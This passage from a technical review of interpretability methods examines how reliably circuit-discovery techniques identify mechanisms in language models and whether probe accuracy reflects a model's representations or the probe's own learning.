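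Selection rules can also remove edges in groups. Wu and colleagues' rule deletes edges that lead nowhere, so a head that loses its only outgoing edge also loses all its incoming edges.

### What fast approximations add

Calculating S exactly takes two forward passes for each edge and pair of prompts. With GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, 100 pairs would take about 6.5 million passes. Edge attribution patching avoids this by using a linear estimate, which multiplies the gradient of the score by the change in the activation, M(x′) − M(x).

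The estimate fails when the score does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose that Y rises one-for-one with the activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and that the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If the activation moves evenly from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 for the last third of the way and zero before that, so the average is ⅓ and the estimate is ⅓ × (−3) = −1.

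Activations often move unevenly, though, because EAP-IG usually takes its even steps in the input. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which two branches of a function have true effects of ⅔ and 1, but EAP-IG scores the weaker branch 11% higher. The weaker branch's activation moves fastest just where the output ignores it, and EAP-IG gives that stretch no less weight than the others. Their own method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. With K steps, activations a⁰ to aᴷ and gradients gₖ, the two scores are:

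EAP-IG: ((aᴷ − a⁰)/K) · Σₖ gₖ

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of an edge typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Under edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. With that much variation, the weaker edge in the example above would score higher than the stronger one more than a third of the time.

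A better approximation can remove only some of this variation. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each set to search for a circuit. In many cases, the four circuits found with CEAP overlapped with one another more than the four found with EAP-IG did, and in the rest the overlap was about equal.

Other variation comes from the model itself. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia 160M. When an edge matters for only some formats, its average effect depends on the share of prompts in each format.

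Training models to have few connections, which Gao hopes will make circuits simpler, does not seem to solve this problem. Wu and colleagues tested such models on choosing the right closing quotation mark in code. Circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in test loss.

### Resampling the prompts

To see how these errors affect whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. From a dataset of n prompts they drew n prompts with replacement, so a typical resample leaves out about 37% of the originals and repeats some of the others. They did this 100 times, searched for a circuit with EAP-IG each time, and compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index:

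J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two 7-edge circuits that share 4 edges have 7 + 7 − 4 = 10 distinct edges in total, so J = 4/10 = 0.4. This looks low given that each circuit contains more than half of the other. A single edge changes J a lot in circuits this small. If the two circuits share 6 edges, J = 6/8 = 0.75, and the only higher possible score is 1.

Méloux and colleagues also searched for circuits on fresh datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The table also shows circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

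| Task | Model | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh data | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, fresh data | Jaccard, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
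| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | |

The averages are hard to compare because they cover different rows. The bootstrap average rises from 0.50 to 0.56 when it includes GPT-2's circuit for agreement, a single edge that every search found. The paraphrase average leaves out agreement. In the five rows that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

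Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, even though individual edges fluctuate with sampling. Oddly, fresh data changed the circuits less than the bootstrap did. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a fresh dataset of the same size, so the two should give roughly equal overlap. For IOI, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on about two thirds of prompts under the bootstrap but on only 15% to 22% with fresh data. The datasets probably differed in size or content, and the search seems to have worked badly on the one used for the bootstrap, which could explain the lower overlap.

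Circuits with higher error are not consistently less stable in the table. The agreement circuits in Llama have the highest errors but are among the more stable under the bootstrap. For greater-than in the basic Llama model, overlap rose from 0.42 with the bootstrap to 0.74 with fresh data, while the error hardly changed. Bad circuits may account for much of the instability on IOI, but not on greater-than.

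If circuits vary because of sampling noise, more data should make them more consistent. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, extracted 20 circuits per image class from batches of 8 to 128 images, and the circuits overlapped more as the batches grew.

### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and varied the scoring method, the way of averaging over prompts and the replacement value. For IOI in Llama Instruct, seven combinations of these settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, which had 6 edges. The lowest score, 0.071, came from a 9-edge circuit that shared one edge with the median circuit, out of 14 distinct edges in the two.

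Two of the seven combinations found the same 6 edges, but their errors were 0.69 and 0.82. They used different replacement values for ablation, which probably explains the gap, since the error of a fixed circuit depends on those values.

The Jaccard index can also be low because two circuits differ in size, even if one contains the other, since it cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. The lowest score for IOI in the basic Llama model was 0.016, for a circuit of 448 edges against a median circuit of 7. That score is 7/448, so the large circuit contains every edge of the small one. Another circuit, with 117 edges, scored 0.042, so it contains 5 of the 7.

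A second measure, containment, avoids this problem. It is the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of post-training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports both measures across three seeds.

| Task | Containment | Jaccard | Jaccard relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205× |
| Agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59× |
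| Induction | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243× |
| Docstring | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45× |

The IOI figures are roughly what would result if one circuit were about 1.7 times as large as the other and contained nearly all of it.

Mahale ran by far the largest test of method settings, on IOI in GPT-2 small. He crossed his seven analytic choices to get 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The average Jaccard index was 0.14, and the median pair had an index of only 0.04. For comparison, two random circuits of k edges from a graph of N edges have an expected index of about:

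k / (2N − k)

At his median size of 200 edges, that is 0.003, so the average pair overlapped about 45 times as much as chance would produce.

Circuit size also strongly affects these scores. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and 60% had exactly 10 or exactly 10,000. His counts imply that in about 47% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so those pairs could not have scored above 0.04 whatever edges they contained. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the methods disagree on which edges matter most.

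Comparing circuits of equal size is more informative. Mahale summarized each circuit by whether the early, middle or late layers were mainly responsible. These summaries differed for 27% of same-size pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods therefore agree only slightly more than chance on this coarse question.

His results also allow a rough comparison of the effects of data and method. When the statements included circuit size, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. Holding the sample of prompts fixed lowered this only to 73.1%, whereas fixing the evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%. For statements this coarse, drawing new prompts had much less effect than the analyst's choices.

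### Counting every edge equally

The Jaccard index weights all edges in a circuit equally, however strong their effects, which Méloux and colleagues list as a limitation. If the 4 edges shared by the two 7-edge circuits in the earlier example each have an effect of 10, and the 6 unshared edges each have an effect of 1, the overlap weighted by effect is 40/46, or 0.87, instead of 0.4.

Some evidence suggests that real circuits have a small core of edges that recur across data and method settings. When Méloux and colleagues varied data and method together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's edges, or about 1.4%, appeared in any of these circuits. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of them, including one from the MLP in layer 10 to the output.

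*CIRCUS* (2026) directly measured the influence of edges found across 25 configurations of a circuit search. The 625 edges (2.5% of the total) that appeared in every configuration had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that appeared in only one. But about 6,200 edges that appeared in some configurations but not others carried 45% of the total influence, so the stable edges alone would only partly explain the behaviour.

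### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee in advance that a circuit will survive changes to its dataset. Their procedure works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability q, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component (an edge or neuron) enters the circuit.
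3. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and exclude it if the share is reliably below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which in practice leaves it out.

The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from earlier work on classifiers, and the idea behind it is simple. If two datasets differ in r examples, a random deletion removes all of those examples with probability qʳ. What remains is then the same in both cases, and so is the circuit. The component's vote share p can therefore differ between the datasets D and D′ by at most 1 − qʳ:

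p(D′) ≥ p(D) − (1 − qʳ)

If p(D) is above τ, p(D′) stays above one half as long as qʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the examples gives r = 1, and deleting 99% gives r = 59.

This argument proves only that the majority vote for each certified component cannot flip, which is weaker than Anani and colleagues' claim that the circuit "provably remains unchanged". Suppose a component gets 96% of the votes, with τ = 0.95 and q = 0.6. After one edit its share could be as low as 56%, which is still a majority but far below τ. A second run of the procedure could then abstain and leave the component out.

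Even with that correction, the guarantee is stronger than a bootstrap in that it covers the worst possible edits, not just typical ones. How much it covers depends on r. A bootstrap resample of 100 prompts amounts to replacing about 37 of them. The certificate for the main IOI circuit allows 9 edits and the greater-than certificate allows 50, so only the second covers a typical resample. Neither covers a change of search algorithm, metric, ablation or model, and Mahale's results suggest that those choices matter more.

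A large r also requires a lot of data. Each language task had 100 prompts, so deleting 99% leaves one prompt on average. More than a third of the time it would leave none, and the result would then depend on how the software treats an empty dataset. An edge that gets nearly every vote here must be one the search finds from almost any single prompt. On image models with 50 images per class, the circuits deteriorated at r = 11 and r = 59, and recovered fully only with 1,000 images.

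Repeating a circuit search many times can take little computing time. On an image model, a single search took one second and 1,000 searches took about 17 minutes, but Anani and colleagues cut the time for all 1,000 to 2.4 seconds by calculating each image's scores once and reusing them. Reusing scores works for methods that average a score over examples, but it would not work for ACDC, because whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

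Certified circuits were also smaller. For IOI, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges to answer every test prompt correctly, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. The certified circuit still had about 4,200 edges, compared with around 20 in the GPT-2 circuits of Méloux and colleagues. On image models, voting alone explains part of the improvement, since keeping every component with more than half of the votes also beat a single search, though by less.

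Their accuracy figures for images need more caution. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, certified circuits classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 78% for the full model. On a collection of especially difficult photographs, the figures were 94% and 7%. A circuit that does so much better than its model is not a faithful copy of it. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

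## Whether structurally different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same computation. If they do, the low overlap between repeated searches would matter less than it seems to. Whether they do is hard to settle in a language model, because researchers can list all the circuits only in a very small network.

### Counting every explanation in a small network

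In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every subnetwork alone, and 85 of them got every case right.

They then searched each of these circuits for valid interpretations. An interpretation gives every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or NOR, and a cut-off that turns its activation into true or false. It is valid if the gates agree with the activations at every layer. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

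A circuit from a similar network shows where such numbers come from. One of its first-layer neurons has three levels of activation, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are on. The neuron computes NAND with a low cut-off and NOR with a high one. Elsewhere, the output neuron takes input from two neurons that, in some interpretations, always have opposite values. Four gates, including "copy the second" and "negate the first", then always give the same answer but count as separate interpretations. The total therefore overstates how many different algorithms fit, because some of them differ only in cases that never occur. Disagreement over the cut-off is more serious, since it changes what the neuron supposedly detects.

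The researchers also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. To test a candidate set of neurons, they recorded its activations on one input, inserted them into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

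As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network.

Requiring perfect accuracy, consistent gates or perfect swaps did not single out one explanation, and neither did preferring the sparsest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity could decide between explanations, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra node.

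Networks trained on several gates at once, up to four, had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model has far more tasks to learn, so it might be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but there is little direct evidence. The largest network in the study learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers, also tiny, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

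### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to very common. A fifth condition, the control, samples words in proportion to their frequency in the training data. Three fresh sets of prompts per condition gave 75 circuits across the five models.

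They found the circuits with ACDC, the edge-by-edge search described earlier. Starting from the full model, it replaces each edge's activation in turn with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated five. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced model. In outline, the rule is:

remove edge e if KL(model, circuit without e) − KL(model, circuit) < τ

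The formula in the paper omits the second term, but the threshold must apply to the increase in divergence, because the finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71, more than a hundred times the largest τ. The researchers chose τ for each model on the control condition and used that value for all five conditions. In Pythia 410M, τ was 0.00025, and ACDC kept about 4% of roughly 80,000 edges.

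| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 14% |

Circuits from different bands had slightly lower overlap (Jaccard index) than circuits from the same band. The gap was statistically reliable in every model but tiny compared with the variation between two searches on the same band. In Pythia 1.4B, average overlap was about 0.37 for circuits from different bands and about 0.39 for circuits from the same band.

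The transfer test asks whether the differing edges do anything particular to their band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

An efficiency near 1 means the edges help in every condition, and one near 0 means they help only in their own. In Pythia 1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points in their own condition and 73 in the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1.

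The paper defines a band's own edges as those found in only one condition, but its numbers don't fit that definition. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The researchers probably added every edge outside the universal core, including many that several bands share. If so, the test shows that whole circuits work almost as well on other bands, which is still the important point. The edges that are unique to one condition look like noise, since only about 1% of them appeared in all three searches for that condition.

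Relaxing the core to include edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Larger models have a smaller universal core, probably because they have more interchangeable routes for ACDC to choose between.

The averages don't show an asymmetry in Pythia 1.4B, where circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the common bands scored only 72% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being somewhat larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. A circuit that lacks some edges needed for rare words is not a different mechanism, but it can't fully replace one that has them.

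### Swapping activations between bands

The researchers also ran an interchange test like the one on the XOR networks. They took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt in one band, inserted it into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer it did so at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

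This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in three of the five models the best layer was the last one, where the residual stream at the final position already holds the answer. Two different mechanisms would pass the swap test if both ended by writing the answer there. The swap shows that the bands store the finished answer in the same format, but little about how the model computed it.

### Scoring by source node or by edge

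The scoring method can hide differences between circuits. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a head sends its output to 200 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, source-level scoring keeps all 200.

For the universal core, source-level scoring gave accuracies of 51% to 99%, while edge-level scoring gave 12% to 62%. The difference was 22 points in Pythia 70M and 85 points in Pythia 1.4B, where source-level scoring made a core that does almost nothing by itself look nearly complete. Source-level scoring also gives the same result for any two circuits that draw on the same components, whatever their edges, so it cannot show whether a difference in edges matters. Edge-level scores are not always lower, however. Miller and colleagues found that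 ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score of the IOI circuit.

### Whether the tests could have found a difference

The main reason to take the negative result seriously is the earlier synthetic task. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating the later MLPs did the reverse.

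On these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, little above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is an easy case, because the two rules use largely separate parts of the network. Mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to tell apart.

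The frequency experiment could reliably detect an advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for circuits on their own frequency band. It found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ablation method, because the advantage vanished when they replaced activations with zeros and was no longer significant when they used means. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, where no advantage could show. So the circuits may still be slightly specialised, but this could account for only a few points of accuracy.

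Circuits found with another method, EAP-IG, led to the same conclusion. Their edges overlapped with those of the ACDC circuits at a Jaccard index of only 0.28 to 0.60, but the EAP-IG circuits also showed no consistent advantage on their own band.

The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" when a noun closer to the verb differs in number from the subject. Across three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits did at most 1.9 points better on their own band, and this advantage was significant in one of five models. The edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four models, which supports the explanation that the asymmetry comes from circuit size.

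### Prompt families in the indirect object task

Other experiments have found differences that are probably real. Franco and colleagues, for example, used a method called ACC++ and found that IOI circuits cluster by prompt format. For each place where an attention head attends strongly, ACC++ identifies the few signals from earlier components without which the attention would fall below a threshold. A signal is what one component writes along one direction that the head reads, so two circuits with the same edges can still differ in the signals those edges carry.

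In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two families, depending on whether the answer is the first or second name. It is the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and the first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Both families use the same name mover head, head 9 in layer 9, but the signals that direct its attention point in partly opposite directions. When the answer comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. When the answer comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong name, and the name mover head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

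The families were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared signals, less clear when they compared edges, and least clear when they compared heads alone. An analyst who compared only heads could miss much of the difference between families. The opposite error is possible with rare and common words, where different edges performed the same function. There, an analyst who compared edges could mistake one mechanism for two.

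The split is less clear in Gemma 2 2B, where several clusters mix prompts with different name orders and wordings. Language models wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so part of each circuit is missing. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether the circuit for one family works on the other.

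### Two ways to repeat a sentence

Language models sometimes repeat the same passage over and over. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of producing such loops, mainly in Pythia 1.4B. In the natural condition, the model continued the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences, always choosing the most probable token, and fell into a loop about 82% of the time. In the other condition, the prompt already contained the looping passage twice. The model generated the same text in both conditions.

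In the natural condition, the model was confident from the start. With prepared prompts, it was much less confident at first and became confident over the first few cycles. Mahaut and Franzon compared attention heads by converting each head's output into a score for or against the next token of the loop. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions, a third only after natural prompts, and a fourth mainly after prepared ones. Some heads also scored against the loop after prepared prompts, which hardly happened in the natural condition.

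They then let the model sample from several likely tokens instead of always taking the top one. When the prompt contained several copies of the passage, the model in the prepared condition mostly kept repeating it. In the natural condition, the model still got stuck repeating text, but often a different passage.

Some of this contrast follows from the design. The first cycle after a natural prompt has nothing to copy, while the prepared prompt already contains two copies, so the early cycles compare writing new text with copying. The heads that still differ in later cycles, when both contexts contain copies, are better evidence of two mechanisms. But the researchers measured what each head's output favours and did not remove any heads, so the model may not need the ones that stand out. Pythia 70M used much the same heads in both conditions.

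### Comparing mechanisms across models

A transfer test needs two circuits in the same model, since an edge in GPT-2 has no counterpart in Pythia. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for two different models that does not require anyone to describe either mechanism. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. Then they check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model, allowing for any linear transformation:

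congruity = 1 − |s − 1|

Here s is the share of comparisons in which the first model is closer to its own variant than to the second model, plus the share in which the second is closer to its own variant than to the first. If both models work the same way, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s and congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2 and congruity is 0.

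Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on six hand-built algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Four sort the numbers and two count to find duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score reflects degrees of difference even when every network solves the task.

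On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each. But models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their mechanisms differed. The missing control is a task that both families solve in the same way. The test also depends on having found the right circuit first, because a variant that changes a necessary component no longer has the same mechanism.

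### Which comparison separates them

Overlap between two circuits doesn't show whether they are different mechanisms. The copying circuits shared few edges but performed the same function, while the two IOI families share a name mover head that apparently responds to different cues. A better comparison is to run each circuit on the other's prompts, score it by edges, and use repeated searches under one condition as the baseline. If both circuits fail on the other's prompts, as they did in the synthetic task, they are different mechanisms. If only the smaller one fails, it may simply be missing edges.

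Passing this test rules out a mechanism specific to one kind of prompt, but it does not show that the model has only one mechanism. All 85 XOR circuits would pass, because they all give the right answers. To find out whether two equivalent circuits are separate routes, an analyst has to remove one circuit's distinctive edges from the whole model and see whether the other still works. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle this for the copying task and that doing so would require such ablations.

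When two circuits share the same edges, the analyst has to test whether their mechanisms differ by swapping the signals that travel along those edges, at a point before the answer is complete. The GPT-2 prompt families are a good test case because the two accounts predict different words. The analyst could take the signals that steer the name mover head in the Jack and Kelly prompt, where the answer comes second, and insert them into the Justin and Daniel prompt, where it comes first. If the signals direct the head to the second name, it should attend to "Daniel" and the model should give the wrong answer. If the signals are interchangeable, the model should still output "Justin".

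## Whether probe accuracy measures the representation or the probe

Probes have almost the opposite problem to circuits. Two teams that train the same kind of probe on the same activations will usually get similar scores but may still disagree about what the scores show. A high score can mean that the language model has computed a property, or that the probe, which has its own parameters and thousands of labelled examples, has learned the property by itself.

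### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to separate these explanations. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of attention, and probed its first recurrent layer for parts of speech. Their control task keeps the sentences and the 45 labels but gives each distinct word a random label, drawn with the frequencies of the real ones. If "dog" happens to draw the label for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test text has that label. The probe can get it right only by recognising the word from its activation and remembering the label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

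selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two default probes score almost the same on the real task, but the MLP can also learn 93% of a set of arbitrary labels, so its real-task score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which sets random parts of the probe's input and hidden layer to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not make the MLP more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made it more selective and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

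The choice of probe is less clear on a harder task. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, got 89.0% right with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP got 92.3% right but did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. (The selectivity of 16.7 in their text is for a bilinear probe trained with dropout.) They accept that some information about sentence structure may be available only to a nonlinear probe, so an analyst who insists on high selectivity could miss it.

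ELMo's layers also ranked differently on accuracy and selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

### A better probe as a better estimate

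Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, consider the choice between "the model represents it" and "the probe learned it" a false one. They define probing as measuring how much information the activation R carries about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, but a probe's average loss in bits is never below it. Therefore:

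I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

Pimentel and colleagues estimate the entropy of English part-of-speech labels, H(T), at 3.61 bits. Their probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the label. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. A better probe always brings the bound closer to the true value, so they recommend using the best one available, however complex.

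They also object to the control tasks themselves. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a problem. The best possible probe for such a task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. If 5% of test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of words, the table is right about 96% of the time (1 − 0.05 × 0.85). Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although people learn vocabulary partly by memorising it.

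The two papers interpret the same errors differently. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's MLP often labelled the word ending in -s as a plural name, and their linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of plurals and of names into a category that ELMo may not represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so the remedy is a still better probe. But the two probes' accuracies differ by only 0.1 points, which is hardly enough to settle the disagreement.

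Their definition implies that a network's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, an awkward consequence that they accept. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work out the sentence from the activations. A network with random weights would also contain the same information, as long as its activations differ between sentences. With a perfect probe, the result would therefore describe the language and not the network.

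To get a more useful number, they subtract what the word alone reveals. A control function c replaces the activation with a fixed vector for the word, without its context, and the gain is:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText word vectors in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's gain over the word vectors was 0.16 bits in English and 0.27 in Korean, but it was positive in only five languages. In Turkish it was −0.13. A true gain cannot be negative, because the word vectors c(R) are derived from BERT's activations R and cannot contain more information. They attribute this to limited training data, which left the probes less able to use BERT's activations than the word vectors. So even this estimate depends partly on how easily a probe learns from a representation, which selectivity was meant to measure. Pimentel and colleagues call for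 a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not provide one.

### Description length

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed such a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose two people both have the activations, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. With K labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ K bits. A probe shortens the message because labels it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits. However, the receiver has to be able to train the same probe.

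In their online code, the sender splits the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on. The first block goes out at the full price. Both sides then train a probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, four labels, and blocks that end at 100, 500 and 1,000. The first block takes 200 bits. If a probe on representation A needs only 0.1 bits per label after that, the total is 200 + 90 = 290 bits. If a probe on representation B needs 1 bit per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, the total is 200 + 400 + 50 = 650 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so comparing their final accuracy would show no difference, but the property is easier to extract from A.

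Random labels take many bits to send whatever the representation, because nothing predicts a word's label before its first appearance. With 10,000 distinct words and 3.5 bits of uncertainty per label, the message takes about 35,000 bits on average, even if the final probe has memorised every label. Description length therefore penalises memorisation without a separate control score. It still depends on the family of probes, the order of the examples and the block boundaries, so lengths from two studies are comparable only if all three match.

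Zhang and Bowman, whom Hewitt and Liang cite, found that probes on an untrained recurrent network tagged parts of speech almost as well as probes on a trained one, but fell clearly behind when the probes had less training data. Hewitt and Liang also found that training part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences made them more selective.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

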